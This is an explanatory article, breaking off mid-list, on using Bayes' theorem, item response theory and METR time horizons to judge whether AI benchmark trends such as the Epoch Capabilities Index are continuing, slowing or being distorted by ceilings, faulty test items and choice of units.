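# Using Bayes' theorem and statistical aggregation to judge whether an AI benchmark trend is continuing

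## What it means for a benchmark trend to continue

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as mathematics problems, programming jobs or science questions, on which researchers score models. The score is usually the share of tasks the model gets right. Developers and outside evaluators publish new scores with almost every major release, and over the past few years the best results on broad measures have risen so regularly that forecasters extend the trend to estimate what next year's models will do. People therefore argue over whether each new model continues the trend. Settling the argument requires some statistics, because scores are noisy, and a clear definition, because people use "the trend is continuing" to mean different things.

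### Records and the line through them

Individual benchmarks eventually saturate, which means that the top models get nearly everything right and their scores are too close to the maximum to tell the models apart. Most arguments about AI trends now rely on two measures intended to remain useful despite saturation.

One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single number per model that the research group Epoch AI estimates from the model's scores on many benchmarks. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It chose these anchors for convenience, and the scale has no maximum. Epoch AI warns that only comparisons between models, or between one slope and another, are meaningful.

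The other is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The tasks are mostly in software. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives GPT-4 a time horizon of about four minutes, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 one of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. The GPT-5 figure describes how hard the tasks are, not how long GPT-5 can work unattended. Models typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. Because time horizons have grown by repeated doubling, analysts usually plot their logarithm, which turns steady doubling into a straight line.

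On either measure, forecasters mostly use only the frontier series, which consists of the models that each set a record on the day they came out. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes this as the default in earlier work by both organisations. Forecasters leave out the other releases because a line through every release would partly track how many small models companies chose to sell. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, with an ECI of 158.6, and twelve days later released GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model with an ECI of 146.3.

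The horizontal axis is the release date because the question is what the best models can do by a given date. Neither measure uses the release date in its estimates. Nguyen and Fithian point this out for the time horizon, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* makes it clear for the ECI. So if the records fall near a straight line, the estimation method did not cause it. Extending the line past the last record gives what Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* calls a "naive forecast". It is naive because it assumes only that the future will resemble the recent past.

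The slope of such a line is its rate of rise. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI put the ECI frontier's slope at 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. No model's score is exactly on the line, and the difference between the two is the model's residual. GPT-5 Pro, released in October 2025, scored 150.3 when the line was at about 152.4, so its residual was roughly minus 2.

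Whether minus 2 is a lot depends on the prediction interval, the range in which the next result should fall with a stated probability if the trend holds. The interval allows for both error in the fitted line and the scatter of models around even a correct line. GPT-5 Pro was just inside Epoch AI's 90% interval for its release date, which ran from about 149.8 to 156.1. The interval widens further past the data, because a small error in the slope shifts later predictions more. By January 2027 it spans about ten points, from 166.2 to 176.4.

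Epoch AI drew that line later, using GPT-5 Pro's result and the six records that followed. A forecaster in October 2025 had fewer points and a less certain trend line, and could reasonably have found it harder to tell whether the result fit the trend.

### Three claims in one phrase

"The trend continues" can mean that the slope stays the same, so the ECI frontier still gains 14 points a year or the time horizon still doubles at its old pace. A forecast that gives a date depends on this claim. The phrase can also mean that the curve is still the same type, a straight line or an exponential, even if its rate has changed. Or it can mean only that models are still improving and setting new records.

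These can differ widely. Suppose nine record-setting models appear on an invented index at half-year intervals, and a straight line fitted to their scores rises by exactly 10 points a year. Then a whole year passes before the next record.

| Years since start | Score | Line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 20 | +1 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 25 | −1 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 36 | 35 | +1 |
| 2 | 38 | 40 | −2 |
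| 2.5 | 46 | 45 | +1 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 3.5 | 54 | 55 | −1 |
| 4 | 61 | 60 | +1 |
| 5 | 63 | 70 | −7 |

The nine earlier scores give a 90% prediction interval of about 67 to 73 for the last date, but the new model scores 63. This is strong evidence that the index is no longer rising along its line at 10 points a year, unless the measurement is faulty or the level has dropped once and the old pace will resume. The score is still a record, so it is consistent with the claim that models are improving.

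The one result is not enough to tell which type of curve the index follows. If the index reaches 65, 67 and 69 over the next three years, it is back on a straight line, but a much flatter one. If it reaches 64, 64.5 and 64.7, it is approaching a ceiling, and a straight line was the wrong shape to extend.

In the real series, the slope has mostly changed by getting steeper. Epoch AI measures frontier progress at 6 points a year before reasoning models and 14 after, so someone who predicted in early 2024 that the trend would continue, meaning that its slope would stay the same, was wrong because progress sped up. METR researchers reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that reasoning models had sped up this growth too, to roughly two or three times the rate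 of earlier models.

Forecasts based on the older rate can soon look too low, even when they allow for a faster one. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra extended the long-run trend and got a time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours for the end of the year. Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours in case the recent, faster pace was real, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, compared with about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged the forecast much too conservative with ten months of the year left, but noted that the new estimate was rough, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

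Claims about the type of curve take longer to test because different curves look alike over a short period. METR fits an exponential to its series partly because linear and hyperbolic curves fit the data up to March 2025 less well. It rejects a logistic curve, an S-shape that starts slowly, steepens and then levels off, because it has seen no sign of levelling. But it acknowledges that the left half of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the early data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. The type of curve also depends on the scale. According to Epoch AI, a gain of five points on the ECI corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon when the ECI launched, so linear growth in the ECI could mean exponential growth in the time horizon.

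The claim that models are still improving is the safest of the three and the least informative. A series of record scores cannot fall, so a slowdown appears only as a gap between records, and it takes time to tell whether a gap means that improvement has stopped. In Epoch AI's September data, the latest record was 162.5, set by Claude Fable 5, which was released on 9 June 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 came out in July and scored about a point lower. Improvement had not ended, though, because by November Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped the index. Their higher scores still did not establish how useful they were. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried both on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and found that neither met the standard the organisation sets for an employee.

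Some critics think benchmarks can only ever show that models are still improving. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that scores may be merely ordinal, meaning that they rank models without measuring the distance between them. A small gain in score could then reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse, and a chart of scores could not show whether AI progress is speeding up. Epoch AI takes the opposite view of its own index, on which a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The objection is serious, but it affects what a bend in the trend would mean more than whether one has occurred. A forecast that the next record score will be 166 can be checked against the actual score, however much ability a point represents.

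### How a result changes the odds

Testing the slope means using Bayes' theorem to calculate how much a new score should shift belief between two hypotheses, that the trend holds and that progress has slowed (or sped up). The theorem is simplest in terms of odds, the ratio of two probabilities. If a slowdown has a probability of 10%, its odds are 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. Dividing the first number by the sum of both converts the odds back to a probability.

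Prior odds are the odds before the new evidence and posterior odds are the odds after it. The theorem then reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is the probability of the evidence if progress has slowed, divided by its probability if the trend holds. A value above 1 favours a slowdown, and a value below 1 counts against it. If the value is exactly 1, the data provide no evidence either way (Orloff and Bloom, 2022, *Bayesian Updating*).

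Suppose a forecaster gives a slowdown prior odds of 1 to 9 and decides in advance what would count as a disappointing score. A new model has a 20% chance of a disappointing score if the trend is continuing and a 60% chance if there is a slowdown. If the model then gets a disappointing score, the Bayes factor is 60 divided by 20, or 3, and the posterior odds are 3 to 9, or 1 to 3. The probability of a slowdown therefore rises from 10% to 25%.

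Out of 100 such situations, 10 are slowdowns, and 6 of those produce a disappointing score. In the other 90, the trend is continuing, but 18 of them produce a disappointing score anyway. So 6 of the 24 disappointing scores come from slowdowns. Most come from continuing trends because there are so many more of them.

Even strong evidence can leave a hypothesis unlikely. Orloff and Bloom give the example of a medical test that catches 99% of cases of a disease and wrongly flags 2% of healthy people. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by about 50. But if only one person in 200 has the disease, the posterior odds are still 1 to 4.

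A forecaster who raises the probability of a slowdown after a disappointing score should also lower it after a score that does not disappoint. In the invented example, a score that does not disappoint has a probability of 40% under a slowdown and 80% under the trend. The Bayes factor is therefore one half, which lowers the odds of a slowdown from 1:9 to 1:18, or a probability of about 5%. Someone who raises the probability after each weak model but ignores each strong one will eventually believe in a slowdown whether or not the trend continues.

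A trend line runs through the middle of its points, so if the trend holds, about half of all new results will fall below it. Of the 13 records behind Epoch AI's 14-points-a-year line, seven lie below it, one of them by less than a tenth of a point. A score below the line is therefore not yet evidence of a bend. To judge whether it is, we have to compare how probable the score was if the trend continued with how probable it was if progress slowed, which requires specifying what a slowdown would have looked like.

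Suppose the expected next score is 80 if the trend continues and 76 if progress has slowed, and that in both cases scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. The Bayes factor for any score is the height of the slowdown's curve at that score divided by the height of the trend's. A score of 77 gives a factor of about 2.7, close to the one in the example above. A score of 78 is two points below the trend line, but it is halfway between the two expected scores, so the factor is exactly 1 and the score favors neither explanation. A score of 79 gives about 0.37, which is evidence against a slowdown even though the score is below the line, because a slowdown would probably have produced a lower score.

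GPT-5 Pro came out two months after GPT-5, long enough for the frontier to gain about 2.3 points at the full slope. If progress had slowed to half that rate when GPT-5 appeared, the gain would have been about 1.2 points. The two hypotheses' predictions were barely a point apart, and the 90% interval was six points wide, so GPT-5 Pro's residual of minus 2 did little to show which was right. The next few records moved back toward the trend line, and GPT-5.2 Pro, in December 2025, was almost exactly on it.

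The same reasoning applies to acceleration. Before GPT-5 came out, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had taken seriously the possibility of very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a time horizon of 8 hours by August. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt estimated that the time horizon had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 210 days historically. Although progress was faster than the old trend, GPT-5's result was still evidence against a very fast year, because a much longer time horizon would have been likely in such a year.

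## Putting different benchmarks on one scale

Evaluators use a statistical procedure to estimate a model's ECI or time horizon from test scores. The size of a residual depends partly on that procedure, so a forecaster who relies on either series needs to know how the estimates are made.

### Why one benchmark is not enough

A single benchmark separates models only while their scores are in the middle of its range. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT and GPT-2, two early OpenAI language models. Both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 was far more capable. At the top of the range, the reasoning models o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so no single one covers the period that forecasters care about.

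Averaging scores across benchmarks doesn't put models on one scale, because most models have been tested on only some of them. In Epoch AI's data, a version of GPT-5 mini scored 78% on practice problems for an American school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath. Its average is 78% if evaluators run only the first test and about 49% if they run both. To compare models fairly, we need to know how much harder one test is than the other.

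### A formula with three parameters

Epoch AI and researchers at Google DeepMind estimate the difficulty of every benchmark and the capability of every model together. They adapted the method from item response theory (IRT), which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. For a given model and benchmark, the formula is:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It gives about 12% at x = −2, 27% at −1, exactly 50% at 0, about 73% at 1 and 88% at 2. So a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and its expected score rises toward 100% as its capability increases beyond that difficulty.

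The slope reflects how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If all of them are about equally hard, models go quickly from failing nearly everything to passing nearly everything. If they range from easy to very hard, scores climb slowly. Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, going from 20% to 80% takes about two and a half years on WeirdML (35 points) and less than a year on ARC-AGI (13 points).

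A steep benchmark is therefore good at separating models that are close together, but it saturates quickly. Even before then, scores near the top are much less informative than scores in the middle. The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified version of the index. A model that scores 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath has an estimated ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while one that scores 95% has an estimated ECI of 176 ± 4. The logistic curve is about five times flatter at 95% than at 50%, so the same noise in the score covers about five times as many ECI points.

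The researchers chose the logistic function as a smooth version of a simpler idea, that scores rise in proportion to capability except where a benchmark is too easy or too hard. They also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which predicted held-out scores about as well. The choice of curve is therefore partly a matter of convenience, but it affects whether equal steps on the scale mean equal gains.

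### Comparing models that never took the same test

The formula can compare two models that share no test by using a third model that shares a test with each. In this example, which uses invented scores, an old model has taken only an easy test, a new model only a hard one, and a model released between them has taken both.

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 73% | not taken |
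| Middle model | 88% | 27% |
| New model | not taken | 50% |

The old model has a higher raw score than the new one, but these scores aren't directly comparable. To put the models on one scale, we can set both tests' slopes to 1 and the easy test's difficulty to 0. The old model's 73% on the easy test is then σ(1), so its capability is 1. The middle model scored 88% on the same test, which is σ(2), so its capability is 2.

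The middle model scored 27% on the hard test, which corresponds to σ(−1). The test's difficulty must therefore be 1 above the model's capability of 2, which makes it 3. The new model scored 50% on the hard test, so its capability is also 3, two units above the old model's. The formula also predicts the missing scores, about 95% for the new model on the easy test and about 12% for the old model on the hard one.

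An error at any step in this chain carries through to the later steps. If the middle model had scored 93% on the easy test instead of 88%, its estimated capability would be about 2.6, and the hard test's difficulty and the new model's capability would both be 3.6. An error of five percentage points in the middle model's score therefore moves the new model's estimate by 0.6 units, even though the new model's own score has not changed. Using many models in the middle reduces this problem, because one odd score then makes little difference.

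### The fit to 1,324 scores

The researchers had 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or about one in five. They ran some of the tests themselves and took the rest from outside sources, where evaluators often set up the same test differently for different models. They left out any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, because such a model does little to link the benchmarks to one another. The remaining gaps are not random, because Epoch AI's staff put frontier models first and cover smaller models less completely, as they said in replies to readers of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Gaps among smaller models affect a frontier series less than gaps among frontier models would.

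A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that make the squared differences between predicted and actual scores as small as possible. This takes a few seconds. There are 253 free parameters and about five scores per parameter.

The researchers have to choose the zero point and the size of a unit, because no set of scores could determine either. The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves them unchanged. The researchers set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65. The ECI instead fixes the scale with two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which it sets 20 points apart.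 They are 0.84 units apart on the original scale, so one original unit equals about 24 ECI points.

Estimates can still be extreme after the scale is fixed. A model that got 100% on every test would have no finite best estimate, because the logistic curve approaches 100% without reaching it. The researchers therefore use L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty that grows with the square of a parameter's size, and set its strength at 0.1. The penalty keeps the estimates finite but pulls them slightly toward zero, most strongly where the scores carry little information.

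Difficulty estimates are also weak for the newest benchmarks. When nearly every model scores close to zero, the results show that a benchmark is hard but give little indication of how hard. Epoch AI thinks its estimates for such benchmarks are probably too high. This makes it harder to track the most capable models, since the record-setting models are often the only ones with meaningful scores on the newest tests.

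### The Bayesian version

The original fit produced one best value for each parameter. To show uncertainty, the researchers measured how far they could move a model's capability before the fit's total error rose by 5%. This is a reasonable way to check how sensitive an estimate is, but the resulting error bar does not correspond to any stated probability. The published index had 90% intervals by September 2026, when Epoch AI gave o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, an ECI of 136.6 with an interval from 133.0 to 138.0.

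In November 2026, Epoch AI switched the index to a Bayesian model. Emilia Álvarez and Barry (2026) write in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the switch makes the uncertainty estimates better justified and lets forecasters compare two AI models directly. It changed how Epoch AI estimates the parameters, but not the formula relating capability, difficulty and slope.

Bayes' theorem applies to a quantity such as a model's capability in the same way as to the hypothesis of a slowdown. The prior is the spread of plausible values before seeing the scores, and the posterior is the spread afterwards. Epoch AI uses flat priors for capability and difficulty, treating every value from −50 to 50 on an internal scale as equally likely, so the estimates depend almost entirely on the scores. For the slopes, the statistical model uses all the benchmarks together to estimate how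 much slopes usually vary. It uses this to moderate the estimate for a benchmark with few scores, which might otherwise get an extreme slope by chance.

Flat priors barely constrain the estimate for a model that gets nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. For models that qualify, it also uses the scores outside that range.

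The new version also treats noise differently. Under least squares, a miss of six percentage points counts the same on every benchmark and at every level. The Bayesian version estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark, so an erratic test counts for less. It also assumes that noise shrinks toward the ends of the range:

standard deviation = 2 × s × √(p × (1 − p))

Here p is the expected score and s is the benchmark's noise level, the standard deviation when the expected score is 50%. If s is 10 percentage points, the standard deviation falls to 6 points at an expected score of 90% and to about 2 at 99%. A model that is expected to score 99% but scores 93% has missed by about three standard deviations, while the same six-point miss at an expected score of 50% is only 0.6 standard deviations.

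The posterior has no simple formula, so a computer draws thousands of samples from it. Each draw is one set of plausible values for all the models and benchmarks. Epoch AI rescales each draw so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 keep their fixed scores. A model's ECI is its average over the draws, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The two anchor models have no interval because the rescaling fixes their scores, even though their capabilities are no better known than those of other models. Every other interval describes a model's position relative to these two.

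We can also use the draws to compare two models directly, by counting how often one comes out ahead of the other. Checking whether their intervals overlap is a poor guide to whether a new model has set a record. Suppose one model has an ECI of 161.5 and another 160, each with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Their 90% intervals overlap, running from 159 to 164 and from 157.5 to 162.5. If the two errors were independent, the first model would still be ahead in about 76% of draws. But two models that took mostly the same tests share many of their errors, because both come out more capable in a draw where those tests are harder than average. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the first model is ahead in about 94% of draws.

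A credible interval covers only the uncertainty that the statistical model represents. For example, it is calculated as if the S-curve were correct. It also depends on technical choices, such as how to handle perfect scores. Epoch AI models the noise with a beta distribution, which cannot produce exactly 0% or 100%, so it records a score of 100% as 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objected to this in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

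The formula for the noise shows why the choice could matter. Suppose a model gets everything right on a benchmark with a noise level of 10 points, and we compare an expected score of 95% with one of 90%. Recording the result as 99.99% instead of 99.9% makes the Bayes factor in favour of 95% about 16 times larger, even though we have learned nothing new about the model. The problem is worst for strong models on old benchmarks, where perfect scores are most common, but it is smaller for a model with many mid-range scores, because those also constrain its estimate.

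### METR's way round the problem

METR also fits logistic curves, but it measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes people, so it doesn't have to estimate difficulty from the models' scores. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the study that found the seven-month doubling time, describes this as inverting IRT, which estimates difficulty from the answers.

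"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" uses 170 tasks that take a person anywhere from about a second to around 30 hours. Picking out which of four files is a shell script, for example, takes about three seconds. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. On the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, and each task's length is based on how long the successful attempts took. The paper then tests 13 frontier models released between 2019 and 2025 on the same tasks.

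The first stage of the analysis fits a separate curve for each model:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. By definition, the probability of success is 50% when t equals h. Some tasks are close variants of one another, such as crosswords of different sizes, so the researchers give each task in a large family less weight.

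The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% time horizon is roughly a fifth of the 50% one. A model with a 50% time horizon of an hour would therefore have an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes. Its chance of completing a two-hour task would be roughly 36%.

The second stage is an ordinary regression of log h on release date, and its slope gives the doubling time. Epoch AI also fits its trend line in a second stage, using ECI in place of log h.

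METR's approach measures models in human time, a unit that people can understand. It also fits a separate curve to each model, so adding a new model cannot change the estimates for old ones. In the ECI it can, because new scores alter the estimated difficulty of the tests that old models took. But METR's time horizons depend on whose time is measured. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix issues in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A time horizon measured against the maintainers would be much shorter. If the ratio were the same for tasks of every length, every time horizon would shrink by the same factor and the growth rate would not change.

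Task length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. The essay *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* points out that METR's curve treats every task as typically difficult for its length, although tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty. It estimates that accounting for this variation would cut the 80% time horizons by roughly a factor of ten. That is a serious problem for anyone deciding which jobs to give a model, but it matters much less for the trend. The correction lowers all the models' time horizons together, and the essay finds that it moves forecast dates by no more than about a year.

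### How well the two measures agree

The two measures use different tests and different ideas of difficulty, so their agreement is a useful check on both. Epoch AI fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models with time horizons published by METR, and kept the rest to test the fit. The R² was 0.85, meaning that capability accounted for 85% of the variation in log time horizon.

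The line is:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

For GPT-4, which has a capability of 1.60, this gives a time horizon of just under four minutes, close to the estimate from METR's data. For GPT-5 it gives about three hours, compared with METR's 2 hours and 17 minutes. The estimates are close enough that one trend can be roughly converted into the other, but METR's measurement is better for finding a particular model's time horizon.

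Some of this agreement arises simply because both measures rise with almost every generation of models, and any two quantities that rise together will correlate. Single benchmarks also rise with each generation, but most of them predict time horizons less well. The median R² was 0.62 across the 18 benchmarks with enough data to test. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, reached 0.75. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models to compare. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning it predicted time horizons worse than guessing the average every time. This is odd because it consists of real software problems and ought to resemble METR's tasks. Combining many benchmarks does seem to capture something that most of them miss individually.

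### What one number leaves out

The formula assumes that a single number describes everything a model can do. Under this assumption, a model with higher capability than another has a higher expected score on every benchmark, whatever the subject, and any reversal in their actual scores must be noise.

The assumption that one scale can rank test-takers on every benchmark fails when people are included. Most adults can solve visual puzzles that language models failed for years, but would do little better than guessing on graduate-level physics questions, where the same models did well. No single scale could rank both groups correctly on both tests. AI models resemble one another much more than they resemble people, so the assumption is safer when only AI models are on the scale, but it is still false. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench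 Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests whether models can work out where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified.

Greg Burnham, also of Epoch AI, measured this pattern with principal components analysis, a technique that looks for the few underlying dimensions along which scores vary most. Epoch AI reports that two components explain most of the variation. The first roughly matches the general capability that the index measures. Burnham called the second "Claudiness", because models that score high on it are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models.

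Epoch AI accepts that the assumption is false but defends it as a simplification that works. Its researchers wanted to see whether the simplest version would give informative results before trying a more complex one. The formula's predictions had an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 0.71 on those with more than 25. Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares the index to an IQ test, which is meant to capture a broad ability useful for many tasks rather than any particular skill.

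This is a fair defence of the index as a summary. It is weaker for judging whether one new model is above or below the trend line, because different models take different tests. If evaluators happen to run mostly coding benchmarks on a model that specialises in coding, its skill at coding will look like general capability. This alone could produce a residual of a point or two, and the risk is greatest just after a release, when only a few scores are available.

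One check is to measure a model's capability within a single field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index but estimates each model's capability only from benchmarks in one area, such as mathematics or software engineering. If a new model is above the trend in software and below it in mathematics, its position on the general index depends heavily on how many of its scores come from each field.

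The weight of each field is also a problem, because it depends on the number of benchmarks and not on how many questions each contains. MMLU, a general-knowledge test with about 16,000 questions, enters the fit as one score per model. If it were split into two tests of 8,000 questions, it would count roughly twice as much, even though no model had answered any new questions. Standard IRT avoids this by working with individual questions. Epoch AI says it would like to do the same, but many benchmarks publish only overall scores, and leaving those out would make the range of tests much narrower. The separate noise levels in the Bayesian version do not remove the problem. A model that is unusually good at coding would beat its expected score on both halves of a split coding test, and the fit would treat the two results as independent evidence.

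Epoch AI tested how much the trend depends on the choice of benchmarks by refitting the model 100 times, dropping a random set of benchmarks each time. With all the benchmarks, frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, or about 13 ECI points. The median across the refits was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the estimates were between 0.43 and 0.64. The rise does not depend on a few benchmarks, but the choice of benchmarks alone makes its speed uncertain by about a fifth in either direction. Dropping benchmarks at random also cannot correct a slant in the full collection, which Epoch AI thinks probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning.

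## Bends that come from the measure and not from the models

The choice of benchmarks can obscure how fast a trend is moving. It can also create a bend in a series while models improve steadily, or hide a real bend. A test's ceiling, the units on the vertical axis and revisions to the test can also create or hide bends.

A disappointing score is weaker evidence of a slowdown when the benchmark itself could have caused it. On a benchmark close to its ceiling, even a much better model would gain little. If a disappointing score there is 80% likely if progress has slowed and 60% likely if the trend is continuing, the Bayes factor in favour of a slowdown is only about 1.3, compared with 3 in the earlier example, so the score hardly changes the odds.

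### Ceilings

Suppose models gain exactly one unit of ability a year and their scores follow the logistic curve that the ECI uses. The last column shows the same models on a version of the test in which 16% of the questions are faulty, so every correct answer to them is marked wrong.

| Year | Ability minus difficulty | Score | Gain in points | Score with 16% faulty questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
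| 0 | −3 | 5% | | 4% |
| 1 | −2 | 12% | 7 | 10% |
| 2 | −1 | 27% | 15 | 23% |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 23 | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 73% | 23 | 61% |
| 5 | 2 | 88% | 15 | 74% |
| 6 | 3 | 95% | 7 | 80% |
| 7 | 4 | 98% | 3 | 82% |

On a chart of the scores, progress seems to speed up for three years and then slow down, although ability rises at a constant pace. With faulty questions, the scores level off at 84%. An analyst who didn't know about the faults might convert those scores back into ability as if the ceiling were 100%, and would then calculate a gain of 0.16 units in the final year instead of 1. Epoch AI adjusts its formula for benchmarks with lower ceilings, but this only works if someone knows how many questions are faulty.

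Steady improvement gives an S-shaped curve on any test with a maximum score, but people often read the top half of that curve as a slowdown. In spring 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor of management at the Wharton School, fitted exponential curves to percentage scores on four benchmarks. The essay *Large language models are not improving exponentially* correctly objects that one of these curves would pass the maximum score of 100% within about six weeks. But it also treats the S-shape of the scores as evidence that AI improvement itself is slowing, which doesn't follow.

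In 2025 a forum writer made this mistake with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems. The writer fitted S-curves to four rankings of models on the benchmark, and every curve levelled off below 80%. The writer considered whether faulty problems could explain this, but thought an error rate above 20% was clearly too high. Epoch AI's review had put the rate at 5 to 10%. The writer therefore preferred the explanation that improvement was slowing.

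For a while the scores seemed to fit the predicted plateau. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) notes that the record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. By June 2026, however, Anthropic was reporting 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5, which is more than 15 points above that plateau.

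Some of the plateau probably came from the benchmark itself. OpenAI had engineers review 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for features that the description left out. That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark, which would put the ceiling near 84% if no model could solve them.

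Claude Mythos 5 failed only about 22 problems, so it must have passed around 60 of the 82. A strong model may sometimes guess what a faulty test requires, but it may also have seen the answer. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its written reasoning drew on release notes that described the required change. Anthropic screens its results for memorisation and has argued that memorisation does not explain Claude Mythos Preview's gains. The early plateau is therefore poor evidence of a slowdown, and the later climb is weaker evidence of rapid progress than it looks. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows that Anthropic had dropped the benchmark from its results by September 2026.

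It would help to have a rule for deciding when a benchmark has reached this state. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the ceiling. If the models are indistinguishable but the ceiling is still far off, they call it stagnated. They measure the problem with an index that runs from 0 to 1:

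saturation index = exp(−(gap ÷ standard error)²)

The gap is the difference between the best and fifth-best scores. Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 29 were at 0.7 or higher on this index, which the study classes as high saturation. Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference.

The count depends heavily on how they calculate the standard error. To keep large tests from having too much influence, they treat a test of 400 questions as if it had only 20, the square root of 400. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth 87%, the index is then 0.91, which they class as very high saturation. With all 400 questions it would be 0.17, which they class as low. They also use the best score so far as an estimate of the ceiling. In February 2026, that would have put SWE-bench Verified's ceiling at 80.9%, four months before a model reached 95.5%. The index is a reasonable warning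 that a benchmark has stopped separating the top models, but a forecaster can't use it to determine whether the models or the test are responsible.

### Units

Measures without a maximum have a different problem: the shape of the trend depends on the scale, even among scales that put the models in the same order. Suppose the time horizon in five successive years is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours. Measured in hours, progress is accelerating, because the yearly gains are 1, 2, 4 and 8. Measured in doublings, the series is 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and progress is steady. Measured by the square root of the number of doublings, the series is 0, 1, 1.41, 1.73 and 2, and progress is slowing down.

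Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that nothing tells us which version is right. The argument has five steps:

1. To say that AI progress is exponential, accelerating or stalling, we need a scale on which equal steps are equal amounts of capability, just as each degree Celsius is the same amount of heat.
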